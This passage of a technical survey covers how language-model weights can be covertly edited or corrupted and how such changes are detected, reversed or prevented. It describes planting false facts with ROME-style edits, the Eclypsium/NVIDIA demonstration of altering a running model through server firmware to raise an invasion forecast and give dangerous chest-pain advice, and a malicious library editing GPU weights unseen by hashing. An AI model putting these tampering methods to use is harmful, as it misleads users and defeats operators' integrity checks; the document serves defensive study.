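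Backdoors are even harder to detect with this approach. A backdoored model answers normally unless the trigger is present, so a list of ordinary questions would probably miss the change, however long it is.

### Reading an edit from the weights

A model has far fewer weight matrices than facts. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with one matrix of the kind that ROME changes. A test that examines matrices could therefore check every likely location of a ROME edit in 32 steps, without anyone having to guess which fact was changed.

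Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried two such tests. The first measures how closely the rows of a matrix point in the same direction. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, ROME pushes more than 80% of the rows the same way, and the average similarity between them rises sharply, in one case by a factor of more than 175, so the edited matrix stands out clearly from those in the other layers. The test fails in Llama 3 because ROME pushes about half the rows one way and half the other, and the average similarity hardly changes.

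The second test uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices ordered from strongest to weakest. ROME has to make the planted fact very prominent, so its change tends to appear among the strongest components. Youssef and colleagues removed between zero and fifteen of the strongest components from a matrix, and each time had the model continue 100 unrelated snippets of Wikipedia text. They counted how many different continuations each snippet produced. With GPT-J, the average was 1.37 for the clean matrix and 2.46 for an edited one. The gap was smaller with Llama 3, where the averages were 1.36 and 1.84.

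This second test doesn't require a suspected fact, training or a clean copy of the model, so it is the most promising of these methods for searching a whole model. But the published figures are averages, and a user would need to know how often a clean matrix scores as high as an edited one. Even if the test wrongly flagged only 1% of clean matrices, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 27% of clean models with 32 layers.

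A tester who knows which matrix somebody edited may be able to read the planted answer from it. In a method for this called EditScope, Youssef and colleagues always feed the model the same five meaningless tokens, or units of text, so that only the edited matrix varies. They insert an edited matrix, train other weights in the model to produce the planted answer, and repeat this with 600 different edits. When they then insert a matrix with an edit not used in training, the model usually produces its planted answer.

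For ROME edits, EditScope named the planted answer between 91% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy stayed between 87% and 99.7% for kinds of facts that were not in its training, such as people's professions when it had seen only birthplaces. A separate classifier, which had to pick the kind of fact from 30 options, was right 65% of the time for GPT2-XL but only 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. Together, the two methods could narrow a search to questions such as "Whose birthplace does this model give as Berlin?"

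EditScope has two drawbacks as a detector. It assumes that the matrix contains an edit, so its accuracy figures don't show what it would output for a clean one. It was also trained on hundreds of edits to the same original model. Anyone who has that model can usually find the changed matrix by subtraction, so EditScope is most useful when the suspect version has also been fine-tuned, a case Youssef and colleagues did not test.

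### Undoing an edit without a clean copy

The same decomposition can remove an edit. Youssef and colleagues dropped the strongest components from the edited matrix and checked whether the model's next word matched the one it had produced before the edit. The table compares this with EditScope, which they trained separately for each editing method.

| Editing method | Model | EditScope names the planted answer | Original answer returns |
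|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | over 70% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% |

The last column shows the best result across all the numbers of components tried. An owner who doesn't know the original answers can't tell how many components to remove for the best result. This matters little for ROME, since removing ten to fifteen components gave similar results in each model. For AlphaEdit, the best number was 475 in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, more than half the components in each edited Llama 3 matrix.

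EditScope also failed almost completely against AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the planted answer being less prominent in the weights than with ROME or MEMIT. Much of the success in this field may therefore depend on older editing methods making planted facts stronger than necessary.

Removing components doesn't require knowing which fact somebody changed, so an owner could do it as a precaution. On six language tests, Llama 3 performed about as well after fifteen components were removed as it had with the ROME edit in place. However, that experiment altered only the matrix known to contain the edit. An owner who didn't know which matrix that was would have to alter many, which could have a much larger effect.

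Holmov and colleagues found another way to reverse edits, which also helps explain why different edits look alike. They trained a single mask, a fixed pattern that sets selected weights in the edited matrix to zero, on 3,000 edits, and it also worked on edits it had not been trained on. The mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the matrix, after which the models again preferred the original answer to the planted one in 68% to 82% of cases. They tested ROME and MEMIT edits in three models with up to seven billion weights.

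Their explanation is that these edits suppress the old fact without erasing it. The changed matrix emits an unusually strong signal, later layers attend to it too much, and the model doesn't output the original answer, though it still holds it. When they applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that ROME depends on this effect. A mechanism shared across edits could help detectors find them, whatever the fact. So far, though, the mask is a tool for repair. Training it requires the original model and a large set of known edits, and using it requires knowing which matrix to repair. The repair also raised perplexity in Llama 3.2, which was 9.46 originally, 9.59 after a ROME edit and 10.14 after the repair.

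An edited model can also be made to give its original answer without changing its weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a reusable addition to the model's input that steers an edited model back towards its earlier answers. Across three models and five editing methods, it recovered the original answer for 80.07% of the edited facts it was not trained on. An auditor could ask each question with and without the addition and investigate any answer that changes. The auditor would still have to choose the questions, and would get a false alarm whenever the answer about an unedited fact changed.

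## Weights changed after loading: the Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

Searching a model for edited facts only helps if the search covers the weights actually used to answer users' questions. An attacker can leave the weight file unchanged and alter the copy in the running server's memory. Eclypsium, which sells security products for firmware and hardware, worked with NVIDIA to demonstrate such an attack on an NVIDIA computing platform, and published the demonstration on 29 October 2026.

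Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the project as a demonstration that a compromised machine can affect a model's reasoning undetected by traditional security tools. The full report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the running model, which exists because any component with enough privilege can change the copy in memory.

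The gap also covers adapters and system prompts, the standing instructions that a company puts before each user's text.

### Components that can reach a running model

In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) calls the host machine the easiest target. The host is the computer that contains the GPUs, and its operating system and graphics drivers control them. An intruder with full control of an ordinary operating system can write to the memory of any program running on it, including the model server.

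Eclypsium's attack requires access to either the server's baseboard management controller or its data processing unit, according to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of CNN's coverage.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server's motherboard. Administrators use it to start, repair and update the server remotely, even when the main operating system isn't running. NVIDIA examined a BMC firmware package common in data centres and found 18 vulnerabilities, ranging from poor handling of credentials to memory corruption. Its researchers had no source code and worked from a copy of the firmware, as an outside attacker might. Their result covers only one package, but it shows that getting into a BMC is a realistic first step in an attack.

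A data processing unit (DPU) is a card with its own processors that handles network traffic and security tasks. NVIDIA sells DPUs under the name BlueField and promotes them as a security layer independent of the host. Because of this separation, an intruder who takes over the host's operating system doesn't automatically control the monitoring on the DPU. But the separation also makes it hard for security programs on the host to see what an intruder does on the DPU.

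Kalaycı reports that an attacker with access to the DPU can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. Many devices need some direct access to main memory because passing every byte through the processor would be slow. Servers can use a hardware unit called an IOMMU to limit each device to certain areas of memory. Without such limits, a device may be able to reach the serving program and the graphics drivers, and an attacker who changed those could also reach the weights in GPU memory.

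| Component | Ordinary job | Possible route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and graphics drivers | Run programs and control the GPUs | Write to the serving program's memory or send commands to the GPUs |
| BMC | Lets administrators manage the server remotely | Change the firmware or settings that the rest of the server depends on |
| DPU | Handles network traffic and security tasks | Write directly to main memory |

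### Two changed answers

CNN published the first account of the research. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the altered models gave faulty and dangerous answers. A Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), describes two examples. In one, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights, which raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care.

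Questioning the model would expose the altered medical answer more easily than the altered forecast. Nobody knows the correct probability of an invasion, so a user has no obvious reason to reject a higher figure. An operator would have to compare the forecast with one from a clean copy of the same model. For the medical answer, a doctor can say in advance what the model should advise.

Kalaycı calls the increase in the forecast significant but gives no figures. The two examples show that the researchers could steer chosen answers, which is a stronger result than making a model fail. The examples don't show how much the changes affected other answers.

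The attack reportedly took less than a minute and gave users no sign of it. Hashing a 140 GB model on one processor takes longer, so an attacker could finish while a single check is still running. Restarting the server from a clean file would remove the altered weights but also erase the evidence. An intruder who still controlled the DPU or BMC could then make the change again.

Geller also quotes the report's warning that a small change could make a model that writes software favour weaker certificate checks or an unsafe outside package. This possibility is separate from the two answers that Eclypsium demonstrated. It is plausible because a programmer might accept a single insecure line in a long and otherwise good piece of code.

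### Conditions for the attack and advice on defence

According to Kalaycı, the attack works only if certain security settings are off. NVIDIA's spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong controls on memory access can block this route. Eclypsium's position is compatible with that, since it says the controls' value depends on how operators configure and use them. The practical danger therefore depends partly on how many data centres leave these settings off, which a demonstration on one platform can't show.

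Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and found them credible. Eclypsium briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It argues that the problem extends beyond NVIDIA's products and that states such as China, Russia and the United States could use similar methods against particular users. The demonstration is evidence that the method works on the tested platform, but the claims about other hardware and likely attackers are Eclypsium's judgement.

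The companies giving advice on defence also have products to sell. According to Geller, the findings show a need for safeguards by the leading AI laboratories and oversight by the businesses that use their models. Eclypsium sells monitoring for servers and AI infrastructure. NVIDIA points to memory access controls and has announced a new platform that adds security monitoring for AI agents. The demonstration is a good reason to turn on existing memory protections, because the attack works only without them. It doesn't measure how well either company's monitoring products would detect the attack.

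Cybersecurity News explains that ordinary security software is likely to miss this attack because it runs at the level of the operating system or above, while the BMC and other firmware run below that level. Comparing the firmware with known good versions could reveal a modified BMC or DPU, but not an intruder who used stolen credentials and left the firmware unchanged.

### Stealthium's test with a malicious library

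An attacker inside the serving program can change the weights without a DPU or a BMC. In October 2026 Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring software, published a laboratory test of such an attack. Stojaczyk and Tinoco built a small language model that knew a handful of questions and answers and loaded it from an unchanged file. A malicious library, which the program imported along with its normal code, then used a ROME edit to change one weight matrix in GPU memory. After the edit, the same command with the same question produced an answer with a different meaning.

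The library edited the weights when the program switched the model from training mode to evaluation mode, the setting for answering questions. An operator who hashed the weights immediately after loading would get a match with the original file and miss the later edit, while one who took the first hash when the model was ready to answer would record the edited weights as good. It is safer to compute the reference value from the verified file and compare the GPU copy with it after the program has finished preparing the model.

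Conventional security tools watch for programs that open files, start other programs or communicate over a network. The edit itself did none of these things. It ran as ordinary GPU work, using some extra kernel launches. A kernel launch is a request from the CPU to run a small program on the GPU. Answering a question already requires many launches, so the extra ones don't stand out by themselves.

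Stealthium's sensor links each launch to the Python code that requested it, so an investigator can see whether the request came from the serving program's normal code or from an unfamiliar library. Stojaczyk and Tinoco present this tracing as part of their existing sensor and describe detection of the weight changes themselves as ongoing research. The test shows that somebody can edit a small model without touching its file. It covered only one model and one planted library, so it can't establish how often the sensor would miss an edit or raise a false alarm on a busy server.

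Legitimate code also writes to weights, so knowing where a launch came from is only part of the task. A server may load an adapter or convert the weights to a smaller format during startup. After that, a deployed model's weights should normally stay the same, so an unexpected write is a good reason for an alarm. This rule would not work during training, when the program changes the weights at every step.

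The route into the program is realistic. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite two popular Python packages that were compromised in 2026, LiteLLM in March and Lightning in April, and ran code that stole credentials. The code in Lightning ran when a program imported the package, while the code in LiteLLM ran as soon as Python started, before any of the application. Code with that access could have edited a model's weights instead.

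Some model files can also run code when a program opens them. Older files often use Python's pickle format, which allows this, while the safetensors format avoids it. But safetensors would not have stopped Stealthium's attack, because the malicious code came from a library and the model file was harmless. An operator could have caught the library before it ran by comparing its hash with that of a trusted version.

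The sensor probably wouldn't help much against a DPU that writes directly to memory. Such a write doesn't require a kernel launch, so there may be no Python code to trace it to. Only comparing the weights themselves, for example by repeatedly computing their checksum in memory, can detect changes made by either route.

### Attestation before the key is released

Confidential computing is meant to keep the host from accessing the model's memory. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Inside it, the model runs on a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The host's administrator can start or stop the virtual machine but shouldn't be able to read or change its contents.

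NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version for its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The design combines a protected GPU with a CPU that has its own trusted execution environment. As with OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, the owner delivers an encrypted model, and the virtual machine receives the key only after attestation. The process runs as follows:

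1. The protected virtual machine starts without the key to the model. A program inside it, the attestation agent, contacts a key service outside the machine.
2. The agent collects evidence from the hardware, such as a signed report from the CPU and another from the GPU. The reports contain measurements, which are hashes and other values that identify the firmware, software and settings in use.
3. The key service passes the evidence to an attestation service.
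4. The attestation service compares the measurements with known good values and with the owner's policy. It can send the GPU's report to NVIDIA's own verification service, and Intel runs a similar service.
5. If the evidence passes, the key service gives the agent a token that records the result.
6. The agent presents the token and requests the key. The key service fetches it and sends it securely to the virtual machine.
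7. The serving program receives the key and decrypts the model inside protected memory.

A modified guest operating system should fail at the fourth step because its measurement no longer matches the known good value. The encrypted model then remains unusable. A harmless update can also fail if its measurement is not on the list of known good values, so the operator has to add it before installing the update. An intruder who can change the list or the policy can get altered software approved, just as someone who replaces a recorded hash can get altered weights accepted.

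The model's owner also has to trust whoever runs the verification. A data centre operator that controls the key service could in principle release the key to any machine. An owner that wants protection from the operator should therefore run the service itself or have an outside party run it. In both cases, the owner still relies on the chip makers, because their keys make the hardware reports credible.

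### Whether attestation measures the weights

In the steps above, the hardware produces its evidence in step 2, before the program decrypts the model in step 7, so the evidence can't include a hash of the decrypted weights. It shows that approved software is about to receive the weights. The owner then depends on that software to load the right weights and not change them.

Other checks can cover the loading step. NVIDIA's design uses signed and encrypted model files, so the software can reject a replaced file. The software could also hash the decrypted weights and include the hash in a later signed report. The report would then identify the model as it was when the software hashed it, but would not show whether the weights changed afterward.

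If someone adds Stealthium's malicious library to the software after the owner has recorded the known good measurements, and those measurements cover all the libraries, attestation should stop the model from receiving its key. But if the library was already there when the owner recorded the measurements, the system will accept it as approved software. The library then runs inside the protected environment with the same access to the weights as the rest of the program. NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against vulnerabilities in the application.

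### Encryption and protection against changes

NVIDIA says its design encrypts memory so that the host can't read the weights while the model runs. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's part of main memory, and the data is encrypted while it travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. But on Hopper GPUs such as the H100, the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, where the chip needs to read them at very high speed. The GPU instead blocks outside access to the protected area of that memory.

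Encryption alone also doesn't protect weights from being changed. Main-memory encryption commonly works on 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold eight 16-bit weights. Someone who alters an encrypted block without the key can't choose the new weights, because the altered block decrypts to what looks like random numbers. They therefore can't make a precise knowledge edit, but they can still damage the model. To prevent that damage, the hardware has to refuse the write or detect the altered block when it reads it back.

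For this reason, access control matters more than secrecy in an attack like Eclypsium's. NVIDIA says its design protects confidentiality and integrity against the host, and treats the host's operating system and the cloud provider as untrusted. A DPU should therefore be unable to write to the protected memory. Kalaycı's list of conditions for the attack doesn't mention confidential computing, so the demonstration is weak evidence about how well these protections would work.

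They also have known limits. The data centre's operator can still shut the model down or refuse to run it, and the application has to secure its own network connections and storage. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken some of these protections, as with DDRop in September 2026.

As long as its protections hold, confidential computing can prevent an outside component from changing the weights, but it doesn't compare the weights with a reference value. If a fault inside the GPU flips a bit, or approved software overwrites a matrix, the attestation report stays the same. An operator needs a separate check on the weights to detect such changes.

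### What confidential inference costs

Confidential computing slows a system mainly when data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU, because one side has to encrypt it and the other decrypt it. Loading a model is the largest such transfer. Suppose the link normally carries 50 GB per second and encryption reduces this to 5 GB per second. Copying 140 GB of weights to the GPUs would then take 28 seconds instead of 2.8. The extra 25 seconds would matter to a company that starts new servers whenever demand rises, but much less to one whose servers run for weeks.

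Once the weights are in GPU memory, answering a question moves far less data across the link. A 1,000-token prompt takes up about 4 KB if the program stores each token as a four-byte number. Encrypting that is quick, although each transfer adds a small delay. The overhead rises again if the model doesn't fit in GPU memory and the server has to keep moving weights or intermediate results back and forth.

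NVIDIA calls its design hardware-accelerated but gives no measured slowdown. A single percentage would mean little without the model's size, the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous users. An operator can measure the slowdown by running the same model and requests with the protection on and off, and should time the start-up separately from the answers.

The required hardware can cost more than the lost speed. Protected PCIe, an NVIDIA mode for servers with several GPUs, requires eight-GPU systems with H100 or H200 chips, according to Cybersecurity News. The CPU must also support a trusted execution environment such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. A company with older servers would have to replace them to use this mode, but it may be able to turn on an IOMMU in the machines it already has.

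## Faulty chips: fleet measurements and fault-injection experiments

A chip with a manufacturing defect or worn circuits can corrupt a model's answers without any tampering and without changing the attestation report. Operators of large data centres have counted how many of their chips make calculation errors, and researchers have flipped bits in working models to see how much harm one error does.

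### How often chips are silently wrong

Reports from Meta and Google in 2021 showed that some faulty processors keep running and return wrong results, although software engineers usually assume that a broken processor will crash. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) covers hundreds of thousands of machines and describes a case in which silent errors made rows disappear from a database. Google's engineers described "mercurial cores", processor cores that fail only with certain instructions, data and temperatures. According to tianpan.co's *Silent Data Corruption Meets Stochastic Software* (2026), Google traced corrupted encryption keys, broken database indexes and the deletion of live data to such cores.

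Those reports were about CPUs, but newer figures include AI accelerators. Meta (2025) reports roughly one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips in the past, and links the rise to accelerators' denser circuits. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar estimate for Google's fleet in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. Their counts for 11 computing platforms range from 318 to 1,857 faulty chips per million, with no clear trend from older to newer generations. They treat these counts as lower bounds because their tests don't find every defect.

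A faulty chip produces correct outputs most of the time. Mitra and colleagues added checks to thousands of training jobs and found that the median defective accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked operation, or about one every 1,090 hours (45 days).

The reference page *Silent data corruption* reports that Meta found six silent corruptions in 54 days of training on 16,000 H100 GPUs, and that Google saw one every week or two in its own training. Meta's rate was one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At that rate, an eight-GPU server would have one about every 49 years, and a service with 16,000 GPUs would have one every nine days. The true rate is probably higher. If one GPU in a thousand were defective and each defective GPU gave a wrong output every 45 days, Meta's run would have contained about 19 wrong outputs. This comparison is rough because it combines data from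 different companies' hardware, but it suggests that many errors go unnoticed.

In the most detailed study of faulty GPUs, *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They report that the company has now found 40, but they don't give the size of the clusters, so readers can't calculate what fraction of the GPUs were defective.

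| Source | Hardware | Workload | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Devices across the fleet | Training, inference and other work | About 1 silent fault per 1,000 devices |
| Mitra and colleagues | Chips on 11 platforms | Mixed | 318 to 1,857 silently faulty chips per million |
| Mitra and colleagues | Defective AI accelerators | Training | Median of one wrong output per 1,090 hours checked |
| *Silent data corruption* | 16,000 H100 GPUs | Training | 6 corruptions in 54 days |
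| Zheng and colleagues | GPUs | Training | 40 defective GPUs |

None of these figures comes from inference alone, and the training figures may not apply to inference. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. All four calculated correctly in the 16-bit formats FP16 and bfloat16, but three failed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A deployed model that multiplies in 16 bits might therefore run correctly on a GPU that would spoil a training job. But two of the four also failed with 8-bit integers, which many deployed models use.

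The figures also provide little evidence about stored weights, because they mostly describe errors in calculation. Zheng and colleagues found that ByteDance's memory, which has error-correcting code (ECC), was not the source of the corruption. A hash of the weights in GPU memory would not have revealed that these GPUs were faulty. Calculation errors during training can still corrupt the weights, because the training program saves the wrong values in its checkpoints, the copies from which it can resume.

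*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists typical error rates of 10^−12 to 10^−11 per bit for data-centre memory with ECC, citing a 2009 field study. At these rates, a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, or 112 billion bits, would have between 0.1 and 1.1 wrong bits. But the list gives no time period for the rates, so an operator can't use them to work out how many weights will change in a month.

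### Testing chips in and out of service

The simplest way to find a bad chip is to give it test calculations while the machine is out of service. Meta does this with a tool called Fleetscanner. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* explains that Meta usually runs the tests when a machine is already down for a firmware upgrade or a repair, so they add little downtime. If a machine fails a test, Meta quarantines it and tests it further.

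Fleetscanner's drawback is that it takes 45 to 60 days to cover the whole fleet, so a defect that appears at a random moment goes untested for three to four weeks on average. Meta's second tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside a machine's normal work and covers the fleet within days. Meta (2022) compared the two approaches using more than three years of production experience. Neither tool can test every combination of data, voltage and temperature that might trigger a fault.

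According to Google's figures for one widely used server platform, a few days of testing before deployment found 12% of the defective machines. Tests on idle or offline machines after deployment, which can each last several hours, found another 29%. Crashes and other suspicious events led engineers to 49%, and checks inside important services found the remaining 10%. These percentages cover all machines with defective chips, including those that crash.

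Crash records are useful because collecting them takes no test time. Mitra and colleagues describe a rule for finding suspect CPU cores from crashes of the kernel, the central part of the operating system. A core is suspect if its machine has at least five kernel crashes in 30 days, at least 80% of them happen on that core, and they involve three or more functions. A software bug would more likely crash the same function on any core. Further tests showed that over 70% of the suspect cores corrupted data silently and fewer than 10% were false alarms. Meta has a similar tool, Hardware Sentinel, which Meta says outperforms its testing-based methods by 41%.

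This approach seems to work much less well on GPUs. When Zheng and colleagues applied Hardware Sentinel's method to ByteDance's defective GPUs, it found only 17.5% of them. Standard stress tests and diagnostic tools found 20% to 37.5%. The defective GPUs had normal temperatures, clock speeds and error counts. Some failed only for certain operations or ranges of input values, which a general test may never use.

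A chip that passes its first test needs testing again, because many faults are found only after deployment. ByteDance found only a quarter of its cases before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute the late cases to wear from intensive calculation. Mitra and colleagues also found many chips that failed after installation, but well before they would expect wear.

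### Comparing repeated results

An operator can also test a chip on its normal workload by repeating a calculation and comparing the results. A ByteDance case shows why one repetition may not be enough. Engineers ran the same training job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss, a measure of the model's error, jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and later jumped again at different points. A software bug would normally have caused the jump at the same point each time.

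ByteDance now automates the comparison with a system called SDCHunter:

1. When training behaves strangely, the system reloads the latest checkpoint and splits the cluster into two halves that process the same data.
2. The GPUs hash the numbers they pass from one stage of the model to the next. Healthy groups of GPUs produce identical hashes, so a mismatch points to a faulty group.
3. Training resumes without that group, usually within an hour.
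4. The suspect GPUs repeat the work alongside healthy ones, with a hash for each layer's results. The first mismatch leads to the defective GPU, usually within another hour.

The first comparison needs fewer than 100 training steps and slows them by less than 4%. Hashing the output of every operation would make training take almost eight times as long. SDCHunter found all the confirmed defective GPUs, but this is a weak test because they seem to be the same 40 that it had identified in the first place. Its 91% result on faults that the researchers inserted is more informative.

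The comparison works only if healthy GPUs produce exactly the same bits. Floating-point addition rounds after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of calculations and of messages between machines. This changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%.

Meta uses a related method on its AMD MI350X accelerators. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), the system repeats a training step and compares checksums. If they differ, it compares results across the GPUs in the server and treats the GPU whose result differs from all the others as faulty. The same check, run before deployment, caught more than twice as much silent corruption as the chip maker's own tool.

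A company serving a model could likewise rerun some of its requests on a second GPU. Rerunning 1% of them would add about 1% to the total computation. But if the median faulty chip errs as rarely in inference as in training, it would take about 12 years on average to detect one of its errors this way. Sampling is therefore useful mainly for finding chips that fail often.

### Single flips in image models

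Fleet data show how often hardware fails, but not how a failure affects a model. Researchers study that effect through fault injection, in which a program flips a bit in a model and measures how the model's output changes.

In the influential early study *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues examined 19 image-recognition models. In the eight smallest, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time. This would have taken too long for the largest models, so in those they flipped only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 parameters. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value, for example from 80% to below 72%. In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of parameters were vulnerable.

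Far fewer than half of all flips are harmful, because each parameter had 32 bits and usually only one of them was dangerous. For VGG16, one of the large models, Hong and colleagues estimate that a flip at a random position has at least a 1.32% chance of causing such a drop. Earlier research had found that random errors in 2,600 of a model's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. The two results are compatible if the damage depends mainly on which bits flip.

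The most dangerous bit to flip is the top exponent bit, which is 0 in any number with magnitude below 2. Almost all weights are between −1 and 1, so flipping this bit changes it to 1 and multiplies the weight by 2^128, which overwhelms everything else in the layer. In the five models for which the study reports the direction of the flips, changing a 1 to a 0 never caused a drop of more than 10%, because it can only shrink a weight or change its sign.

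ReLU, a function that most of these models apply after each layer, limited the vulnerable parameters to about half. It replaces negative results with zero, so a huge negative weight often has no effect on later layers. Hong and colleagues tested this explanation by training one model with a different function, PReLU, which lets negative results through. In that model, 99% of the parameters were vulnerable, compared with 50% in the same design with ReLU.

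Limiting how large values can become greatly reduces the share of a model's parameters that are vulnerable. In AlexNet, a version of ReLU that caps outputs at 6 cut that share from 47% to 3%. In a model that recognises handwritten digits, storing the weights in low-precision formats cut it from 50% to between 1% and 2%.

### Random flips in language models

Language models differ from these image models in design and number format. They also generate answers one token at a time, so an early error can affect everything after it. The average effect of one random flip is still small. Huang and colleagues tested three language models on 13 tasks, flipping one bit per trial. When the flip occurred in the weights while the model read the prompt, average accuracy fell from 83.71% to 82.05% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions and from 61.22% to 59.29% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The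 largest drop on any task was about five percentage points.

These averages combine a few very harmful flips with many harmless ones. In Phi-3.5-mini's calculations, flips in the top exponent bit lowered accuracy on BoolQ by about 21 points. An FP16 number has 16 bits, so one in sixteen random flips hits that bit, which by itself would lower average accuracy by 1.3 points. The measured drop for flips at random positions was also 1.3 points, so the top exponent bit can account for nearly all the damage.

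Integer weights show a similar pattern. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with 8-bit weights. Each trial flipped a random 0.03% of the weights' bits, or roughly 200,000 bits at once. The model worked almost normally in most trials, but in 26 of them (5.2%) its perplexity rose above 100, which means it could no longer predict text usefully. When the researchers repeated the flips from some of these 26 trials one by one, they found single flips that were enough to cause the collapse.

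The worst single-bit flips are much more harmful than random ones. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested bits that search methods from attack research had picked as likely to do damage. The study covered three language models with 8-bit weights and nine vision-language models (which answer questions about images) built on those three. Each method supplied 64 bits per language model, and the researchers flipped them one at a time.

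With the most damaging method, 61 of the 64 flips raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 8.43 to over 1,000. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 63 of the 64 reduced Llama's accuracy by between 10% and 50% of its original value. In Mistral 7B, 62 of the 64 reduced accuracy by at least half. Both models may have been reduced to guessing, and the difference between them may come from their starting scores. Guessing among four options gives about 25% accuracy, which is a 47% loss from Llama's original 47.1% but a 61% loss from Mistral's 64.1%.

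Gemma 2 2B seemed much sturdier. None of the 64 bits from that method lowered its accuracy by as much as 10%. But a different method found three bits that cut it by at least half, so passing one such test doesn't show that a model has no dangerous bits.

Flipping the same 64 bits in the three vision-language models built on Llama 2 also cut each model's accuracy by at least half, even though further training can change the weights. These results describe a worst case, and an accidental fault would rarely hit one of the selected bits.

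### Why many flips do nothing

Many flips, such as those in the lowest fraction bits, change a weight too little to matter. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the model always chose the token with the highest score, so a small error in the scores had no effect on the output unless it changed which token scored highest.

Later layers can also dilute an error. Huang and colleagues found that faulty calculations did the most damage in a model's last three or four layers, after which little remains to correct them. Earlier errors pass through more normalisation steps, which rescale a layer's numbers, and through connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. A matrix that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one was the most sensitive part of the last layer. Faults there lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 76.78%. Huang and colleagues suggest that compression concentrates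 an error while expansion spreads it out.

Those layer results come from one-off errors in calculation, so they may not hold for stored weights, where an error affects every token. Wen and colleagues flipped stored weights and found that the attention and feed-forward parts were the most sensitive, while the table that converts input tokens into numbers was the least sensitive. One likely reason is that a prompt uses only the table rows for its own tokens. Size also matters, because the feed-forward parts typically hold more than 60% of the weights and so receive more flips at the same error rate.

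A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. A flip in an unused expert has no effect on that token. On ARC, a set of science questions, one flipped weight lowered the score of a mixture-of-experts version of Phi by 0.66 percentage points, compared with 1.38 for the ordinary version. The router is vulnerable because a single error in it can send tokens to the wrong experts, but it holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

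Switching to a more fault-tolerant number format isn't always worthwhile. Huang and colleagues tried 8-bit integers for the most sensitive matrices in Phi. With a fault present, accuracy on BoolQ rose from 79.35% to 81.74%, but without one it fell from 84.00% to 82.93%. The change would improve average accuracy only if faults affected more than about 31% of answers, which is far above any rate seen in a working fleet. Using integers makes more sense when the operator already wants them to save memory.

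Experiments that flip a single bit may also underestimate the harm from a defective chip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports more than three million simulator hours of testing faults in a GPU's circuits. Of the errors that flipped bits in a result, a minority flipped only one. Other faults turned the result into zero, infinity or NaN ("not a number"). In Huang and colleagues' tests of Phi, average accuracy over the 13 tasks was 65.5% without a fault, 64.0% with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.9% with two in the same weight.

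### Whether the damage shows in the answers

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, classify faults by whether the output stays the same, the program crashes, or the output changes without warning. They count a change in even one token as silent corruption, so a correct answer in slightly different words is grouped with a wrong one. Operators care mostly about the wrong answers, some of which are much easier to notice than others.

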